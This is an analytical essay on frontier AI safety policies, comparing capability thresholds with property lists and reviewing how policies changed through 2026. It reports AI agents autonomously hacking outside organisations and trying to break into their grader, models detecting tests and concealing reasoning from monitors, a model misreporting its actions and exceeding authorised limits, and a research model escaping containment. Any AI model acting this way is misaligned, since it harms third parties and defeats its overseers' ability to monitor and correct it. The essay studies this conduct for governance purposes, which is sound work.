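| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

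These are thresholds in the style of a frontier safety policy. The middle biological tier, for example, uses the same standard as the "High" threshold OpenAI applied to ChatGPT Agent in 2025. OpenAI also put in writing its 2025 precaution of treating a model as over a threshold when tests cannot rule this out. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards.

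OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. The tiers mostly describe whether a model could deceive people or escape monitoring, not how likely it is to try.

OpenAI's approach to manipulation is also exploratory and has no tiers. Monitoring after release may well work better, as OpenAI believes, but the lack of tiers is hard to reconcile with the Code, which allows criteria other than tiers only for risks outside its fixed list. The public document is a summary, so OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail. If it has not, the Commission could ask for it.

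OpenAI's document draws on both approaches, citing NIST's framework, with its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies. But it covers only the four risks that every signatory must assess. The Code also requires an open-ended search for other risks that considers discrimination and privacy, and the published document includes none from that search. It doesn't address, for example, a person losing a job because of a biased shortlist.

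Properties are more prominent in Anthropic's documents, but they serve as evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives eight claims in its argument about misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Only one is mainly about what the models are able to do. Four concern harmful tendencies, including whether the models have a severe tendency that nobody has noticed, and two concern whether safeguards would prevent the harm. The hybrid has grown in this direction because a company that cannot rule out that a powerful model is able to sabotage its work must also consider the model's tendencies to judge whether it is safe.

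### Which promise counts?

Anthropic also separates its legal duties from its own policy, because it wants the policy to concentrate on the few risks it considers most serious. It has published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* to meet its statutory obligations, and it refers readers of the Responsible Scaling Policy to separate documents for SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

The separation has already affected what Anthropic's own policy covers. In version 3.0, Anthropic removed, without giving a reason, radiological and nuclear weapons and also cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. The law still covers these dangers, so Anthropic cannot end its legal duties concerning them by revising its policy.

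Separate documents could encourage companies to promise more, because companies could set ambitious goals in a voluntary policy without risking fines for missing them. But a company could also put its strictest promises in the voluntary policy, which no regulator enforces, and include only the legal minimum in its binding framework. SB 53 gives companies a stronger incentive to do this, because each promise added to the official framework creates another way to break the law.

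## July to December 2026: Models held back for how they behave

Both of OpenAI's policies set their thresholds mainly by what a model can do. In July 2026 the company had to answer for a break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face that its models had carried out without being asked. OpenAI had been testing the models as a group of AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to Fortune (2026), the agents planned and carried out the attack autonomously.

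According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. METR investigated and reported in August. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, METR found that the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program grading them.

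The safeguards in Karnofsky's weapons example are meant to stop people who want dangerous advice and thieves who want the weights. The July attack involved neither. In September, OpenAI included among the cyber risks of its next model harm that the model might cause "even in the absence of a malicious user", during development as well as after release.

OpenAI also said, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the agents were more dangerous inside the company than they would have been in its public products. Testers often remove safeguards to find out the most a model can do, so a model's tendencies may matter most during tests of its abilities.

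Other developers had similar incidents. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations, and that Meta's Muse model hacked another company during a test. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

### Above the highest threshold, and released

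On 7 August OpenAI decided it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its next main model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. The 2025 version of the framework requires OpenAI to protect a Critical model during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training", where alignment means that a model acts as its developers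 intend and responds to human oversight. It said this required going beyond its existing framework. It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

In September OpenAI confirmed Astra as its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company released the model but gave only a few partners access to its most advanced cyber abilities. It admitted that the limits would also prevent some legitimate cyber defense work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

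Up to this point the capability threshold had worked as intended: Astra crossed it, and stronger protections followed. But OpenAI had also required an alignment evaluation before employees could use the model, and the evidence about Astra's behaviour was less clear than that about its abilities. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. She says the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and that the company still released it.

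OpenAI therefore treated doubts about ability more cautiously than doubts about behaviour. It acted as if Astra was capable of major cyberattacks because it could not rule this out, but it did not go as far as withholding Astra when testers could not tell whether the model was safe. OpenAI could defend this decision by pointing to the monitoring it had added to catch misbehaviour that the tests had missed. That defence is weaker for a model that writes down less of its reasoning when it knows about the monitor.

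### Held back for dishonesty

Later in September, less than a month after Astra's release, OpenAI scrapped the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by Mowshowitz. The new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. It was also worse at staying within what users had authorised, continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

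Suppose a user asks such a model to tidy a folder of contracts. If it deletes two of them and says it deleted nothing, it has deceived the user. If it emails the other party to a contract to ask for a missing page, it has gone beyond its task. A less capable model could do both of these things.

Both faults are propensities, and Jain did not cite a crossed capability threshold as a reason for withholding the model. OpenAI had just released, with restrictions, a model that exceeded the company's highest threshold, and then withheld the next one because of its behaviour. An auditor using the EU's 2019 guidelines would have recognised both faults. The guidelines asked for transparency and human oversight, and a user who gets a false account of what a system did cannot oversee it. OpenAI therefore held back GPT-6.1 Astra for something much closer to a failed property than to a dangerous ability.

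It is less clear what standard the model failed. Jain compared it with its predecessor rather than with a fixed limit. If GPT-6 Astra misreported its actions in, say, 2% of tasks, a rule that each model be no worse than the last would allow 2% indefinitely.

OpenAI may also have given up less with this decision than it seems. GPT-6 Astra was still new, and the company hopes to train later models from the same base. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, saying that the model would not have been good for users. A company may shelve a product because it is disappointing rather than to keep a safety promise, and OpenAI had not published a promise that required it to stop.

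In a separate event on 20 September, a research model in training got limited access to the internet despite the barriers around it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The pause did not include GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What a model must show at each stage

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering training runs. Feakins and colleagues had complained that AI companies write safety cases only when a model is finished, and these would begin much earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, each safety case would rest on training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. Under the guidelines, developers should also track how often a model recognises tests, and set levels at which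 this blocks further progress. This is a standard if-then threshold, but it is triggered by a sign that behavioural tests may no longer be reliable.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" that it cannot yet make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve a run. Mowshowitz thought the plan would be a big improvement if OpenAI carried it out, but doubted it would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if something stopped it. Otherwise, a company with good barriers could report few incidents while its models kept trying to get past them.

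OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, extended the approach to a model's whole life cycle. A model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. The table draws on that post and on IT之家's summary of it.

| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI relies on | Evidence it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments with no live internet access | Mainly containment and monitoring, because alignment is still uncertain | Tests of alignment and monitorability, and attempts by its strongest models to escape |
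| Internal deployment | Employees' practical work, with wider access to the internet, Slack and code | Increasingly alignment and controls on the whole system, plus monitoring whenever the model uses tools | Whether the protections together suit the model's abilities and its new access |
| External deployment | Products for people and organisations outside OpenAI | Alignment and controls on the whole system | The same judgement for public access, after monitorability tests |

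Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model can behave badly and still be monitorable. One that writes "I will cheat on this task" and then cheats is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it, and OpenAI would prefer the first if it had to choose.

Capability still matters in this scheme because the protections must be sufficient for what the model can do. But a model can now be stopped at a review for behaving worse than the last one, even if it is no more capable. OpenAI runs these reviews, its Safety Advisory Group may look at the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

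Some outsiders have also begun to look. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions:

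- Training did not reward it.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

None of these is a claim about what a model is unable to do. The third depends on the last, because a clean record of internal use is weak evidence if nobody would have noticed an attempt.

The terms of access limit what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September.

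### Two announcements on 30 November

Anthropic, which had dropped its promise to pause in February, announced its own delay on 30 November. It had moved the pre-training of its next model, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. He stressed that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

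Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, several times longer than his own company will.

The two-week waiting period starts when a model reaches a certain level of ability, as a capability threshold would require. But the model does not have to pass any test before the wait ends, so the rule only delays the risk unless someone uses that time to learn about the model's behaviour.

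It is also hard to check from outside. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that safety research is exempt from the wait and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. No one outside the company had seen the original November date for pre-training either. The best evidence that the delay was real is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed on 26 October, which disclosed a delay of more than a month and where a false statement would carry legal risk. But the prospectus also shows that Anthropic told investors about the delay weeks before announcing it as a safety measure.

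Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments before training. These would cover alignment, monitoring and security, and regulators could block the training if they found the risks unacceptable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the idea but doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game.

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people in intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

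They would base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. One takes the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, finds the geometric mean of these probabilities, and divides 1 by the result. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, for example:

perplexity = 1 ÷ √(1/2 × 1/8) = 4

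On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower score.

This kind of threshold is more like a compute threshold, useful mainly as a first filter. Unlike "the model can help a beginner make a weapon", it doesn't describe a danger, and nobody can say what harm a model with a given perplexity could do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could therefore become much more capable in use without crossing a threshold. OpenAI published its own scores over time, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

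The proposal is more original in what it would require a developer to show at the first threshold. OpenAI says the criteria should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Reaching a certain ability would trigger the requirement, but the main condition for going further would be a property of the model itself, whereas most earlier commitments had asked for protections around the model, such as filters and secure storage. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce it and what part governments would play.

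### Have the approaches merged?

These decisions could mean the two approaches are merging. Capability still determines how strict the protections must be, but a model can now fail because it is dishonest, ignores limits or hides its reasoning. Property lists had always included qualities like these without specifying which results should stop a release. One such result stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

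Alternatively, developers may have borrowed only the properties that are relevant to catastrophic risk. A powerful agent is easier to control if it reports its actions honestly, respects limits and can be monitored. A model that misreports what it has done is harder to direct or shut down, and loss of control is one of the risks that OpenAI covers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 30 November do not mention discrimination, privacy or redress for people harmed by a system.

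Even the properties that developers borrowed have changed. The EU's expert group wanted transparency for the people a system affects, so that a rejected applicant could get an explanation. Monitorability lets the developer see the model's reasoning but gives the applicant no explanation.

The main evidence against this second view is Altman's explanation, which was about users rather than catastrophe. A false report about a folder of contracts is an ordinary product defect, and a company might fix it for the same reason it fixes a crash. But dishonesty is also dangerous in a model that can attack well-protected systems, so this case cannot show which concern mattered more to OpenAI. A better test would be a frontier model withheld because it discriminated or leaked personal information, with no plausible route to disaster. None of the decisions from July to December was of that kind, and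 the second view therefore fits the record better so far.

That record comes mostly from the companies. Jain's account of GPT-6.1 Astra relies on OpenAI's own tests, and a company has reason to say it held a model back out of caution rather than because the model wasn't good enough to sell. The July incident is better documented, because Hugging Face itself found the intrusion and METR investigated. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, but no court has ruled on the claim.

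## 2019–2026: How long each kind of rule has lasted

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI have not changed since April 2019, even though developers have since released ChatGPT, models that reason at length before answering, and agents that can break into other companies' computers. This may mean that the property list is the better design, but a rule can also last because it has too little detail for any new technology to prove it wrong.

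### Speed limits and reasonable speeds

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "Drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, because legislators settle what it requires before anyone drives. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and a court may decide what was reasonable only after a crash. (Technical standards, such as the EU's new one for quality management, are a different thing.)

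*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of each. A rule usually costs more to write because its details have to be worked out in advance. A standard tends to cost more to use because drivers have to interpret it before they act, and courts afterwards. If people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are also more likely to follow it than a standard whose content courts decide later. But a rule fits some cases badly. The 50 km/h limit, for example, slows a careful driver on an empty road and allows a reckless one to drive at 50 in fog.

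This suggests that a rule is worth the effort when similar cases come up often and change slowly. Hiring decisions fit that description, while dangerous new models are rare and differ from one another. Yet the EU wrote an open standard of fairness for hiring tools, and Anthropic's first policy set exact figures for testing dangerous abilities. Anthropic had a good reason to set figures in advance, because people often decide what a standard requires only after an accident, which in this case could be an epidemic that a model helped cause.

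Property lists mostly contain standards, and threshold policies were supposed to contain rules, but there are exceptions to both. The recruitment firm's 5-point limit is a rule about a property. A threshold of "significant" help with a weapon is closer to a standard, because someone has to decide what counts as significant after seeing the test results.

### Laws that name no technology

Technology neutrality is the related principle that a law should regulate what a technology does and avoid naming particular techniques. A neutral law should last longer and treat old and new technologies alike. The EU applied the principle to telecommunications in 2002, and those rules largely kept working as the industry changed.

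Legal scholars have been more sceptical of technology neutrality than legislators have. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treated the principle as a policy "one-liner" and separated its possible meanings. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, also found that people use the term in several senses, and questioned whether neutral laws achieve what legislators want. *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* goes further and argues that the principle is often self-defeating. It cites American copyright law, which has relied on technology-neutral default rules for four decades and has still needed many revisions.

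Bennett Moses argues that neutral drafting may properly handle the technologies that exist when legislators write a law, but is ineffective once technology changes. She wants lawmakers to focus on the wider legal system, so that it keeps treating technologies fairly as they develop.

The AI Act supports her argument. In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission described the Act as future-proof and attached most duties to what people use a system for. This seemingly technology-neutral approach assumed that each system has a purpose its provider can state in advance. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators had to deal with models that could serve almost any purpose. France, Germany and Italy objected that separate duties for such models would regulate the technology itself rather than its application. They were right about that, but without those duties nothing in the Act would have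 directly covered the pathogen question on the chat page.

Another advantage of a law that names a technology is that legislators have to debate it again when it goes out of date. Under a technology-neutral law, standards bodies and regulators can make the same choices with much less public attention.

### What the companies rewrote

Anthropic's first policy set several precise rules for testing, such as testing its models every three months and leaving a sixfold buffer of computation between a model that passed its tests and one that reached the next threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It also reported that some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and that in one area testers had not specifically designed their tests to establish the buffer. The company judged that these lapses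 posed minimal risk.

In version 2.0, published at the same time, Anthropic extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. It also dropped the buffer figure and the 1% limit on the cost of drawing out a model's abilities, explaining that specific methods may become outdated and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. Anthropic was turning its rules into standards, so its staff would have to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold instead of running a fixed set of tests.

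The threshold for automating AI research shows another way a rule can fail. Anthropic added it in October 2024 and split it into two levels the following March, one for models that could fully automate entry-level research and one for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 instead set the threshold at models that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 the company clarified that it meant AI progress.

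Anthropic revised the threshold again in July. It decided that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it just as much, leaving overall progress steady. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold had gone through five versions in 21 months, but the last two changes came from unclear wording, not new technology. "Fairness", on the EU's list, is at least as ambiguous, but the list sets no date by which anyone must decide whether a system is fair enough.

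OpenAI has published fewer versions. OpenAI (2023) called its beta Preparedness Framework a "living document" and replaced it in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger. This loosened the old "medium" limit less than it seems, because that limit applied to risk after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do without them. But OpenAI did loosen its rules by saying it might release a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one.

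The rewrite also covered misaligned models that a company uses internally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change, called this much better than the old text, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would revise the framework again, but no new version seems to have appeared by November.

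Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. The first covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research (Google DeepMind, 2024). Version 2.0 added deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Version 3.0 extended the company's approach for AI research to large-scale internal use, according to a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering. Version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels", which prompt an assessment and proportionate protections before a model reaches a critical level.

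*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders. In May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its level 3 security standard. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. The two companies work with similar technology but reached opposite conclusions about insiders within a year, so technical change cannot explain every revision.

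### What the new technology changed

Property lists needed less rewriting. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised its principles in May 2024. It kept all five principles but added, for example, that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves badly. NIST covered generative AI in a companion document.

The table compares five technical changes with the revisions that seem to have followed from them.

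| Technical change | Property lists and the laws based on them | Threshold policies |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | The EU's 2019 list stayed the same, the OECD revised its principles, and EU legislators added separate duties to the AI Act | No rewrite, because companies wrote the policies for these models |
| Reasoning models that use more computation when answering | No specific change | Anthropic replaced fixed figures for elicitation and buffers with general requirements |
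| Agents that use tools | No specific change | OpenAI required monitoring for more of its training and testing, and said it would revise its framework |
| Extensive use inside the developer | No specific change | OpenAI and Google DeepMind extended their policies to internal use, and Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models |
| Cheaper training | No specific change | Little change, because company thresholds mostly depend on ability |

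Some of these links are clearer than others. OpenAI explicitly connected its new monitoring to the Hugging Face attack. Its monitoring had previously concentrated on internal use and its largest training runs. OpenAI now required it for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools on models at least as capable as one called Sol. Anthropic said its figures were outdated because of new research in general, and did not mention reasoning models.

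Property lists can also miss the danger from AI systems that developers use internally. The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on a system's purpose, and helping a developer do AI research is not a listed purpose. The list's wording could stay the same because it never covered this danger.

### Why compute thresholds age

Cheaper training barely affects thresholds based on ability but greatly affects those based on computation. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations and SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ are rules in Kaplow's sense because a developer can easily work out before training starts whether a model will exceed them. But the relationship between computation and ability changes over time.

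Suppose that a model trained with exactly 10²⁵ operations has a certain level of ability, and that better methods halve the computation needed for that level every year. Two years later, a developer needs only a quarter as much, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer also lets its model use much more computation on each answer, which improves the answers as much as five times more training would. Measured by the methods of two years earlier, the model is equivalent to one trained with:

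2.5 × 10²⁴ × 4 × 5 = 5 × 10²⁵ operations

The model was trained with a quarter of the compute in the EU's figure, but it is as capable as an older model trained with five times that figure. These multipliers are invented, and real ones are hard to measure and probably differ from task to task. Still, both gains raise capability, and the legal figure counts neither.

The Commission could lower the figure. To catch every model at the original level of ability, it would have to cut the figure by a factor of 20, from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²³. But that would also catch weak models that developers trained years earlier with worse methods.

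The figure can also become too low as leading developers spend more on training. A model just above 10²⁵ then falls further behind them, but the Act still presumes that it is one of the leaders. The Commission would have to raise the figure to keep identifying the leaders but lower it to keep catching a fixed level of dangerous ability, so one number cannot serve both purposes for long.

Anthropic's own policy partly avoided this problem. Version 2.0 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which accounts for better training methods, or after six months of improvements made since the original training. The EU combined its rule with a standard by letting the Commission designate models below the figure. That power covers the capable, low-compute model in the example, provided that someone notices it.

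### Is a long life a good sign?

The EU's list has lasted partly because fairness, privacy and human oversight matter whatever the technology. The fairness requirement didn't need rewriting when recruiters switched from simple scoring software to language models. A threshold policy that needs a new version every few months is hard for employees to follow and for outsiders to check, and a company can relax it just before it would apply.

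But the list has also lasted because the expert group left hard choices, such as the largest acceptable shortlisting gap, to others. In Kaplow's terms, the group avoided the work of writing a rule, and every firm and inspector now has to do the work of interpreting a standard. The list shows no sign of becoming outdated, but most of the technical standards that would make it precise are still missing.

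Thresholds can be defended on the opposite ground, that frequent revision shows people are checking the policy against experience. Because Anthropic had promised to test every three months, it could report that it had finished its tests three days late. If it had promised "regular" testing, it would have had nothing to report. The first version of its policy failed in public, and Anthropic could then explain what had gone wrong.

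That defence works better for corrections than for relaxations. A company that drops a test because a better one exists has learned something. But when a company narrows a security requirement in the same month that it releases the model the requirement applies to, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it learned something or needed an easier rule. They can at least raise the question with Anthropic, because it publishes a change log. All twelve policies that METR compared provide for updates, so none was meant to be permanent.

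How long a rule lasts also seems to depend more on how precise it is than on whether it concerns a property or a capability. Anthropic's and OpenAI's loosely worded thresholds for helping beginners with weapons carried over into their 2026 documents, while Anthropic's exact figures for testing lasted less than two years. An employer that promised to keep every hiring gap below 5 points might have to revise that promise just as often.

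### Rules designed to be updated

Regulators can also plan for a rule to go out of date. The EU's Code of Practice does this by always requiring a tier that the model has not reached. It also requires a developer to reassess its whole framework at least once a year, or sooner if the developer has reason to think it is no longer adequate. California requires large developers to review their frameworks every year.

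Anthropic had already tried something like the Code's requirement. In 2023 it promised to define each new safety level before it built models at the level below. In March 2025, four months before the EU published the Code, it dropped this promise because dangerous abilities did not arrive in groups that matched its levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring separate tiers for each risk, so a model can be at tier 3 for cyberattacks and tier 1 for biological weapons.

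Neither design ensures that the next threshold will be set at a useful level. The developer of the chat model could define its next tier as an ability so extreme that no model will have it for ten years, so it would have an unreached tier but get no useful warning from it. The yearly review has a similar weakness, since the developer carries it out and may conclude that nothing needs to change. The AI Office can question both decisions, the kind of institutional check that Bennett Moses considers more important than the drafting.

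Legislators also built update procedures into the AI Act. The Commission can change the compute figure through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. Every year, it must consider whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need amending. It can add a high-risk use by delegated act, but only within the eight areas the Act already names, so covering a use in any other area would require new legislation. This limit makes the rules slower to change but leaves elected legislators in control of their scope.
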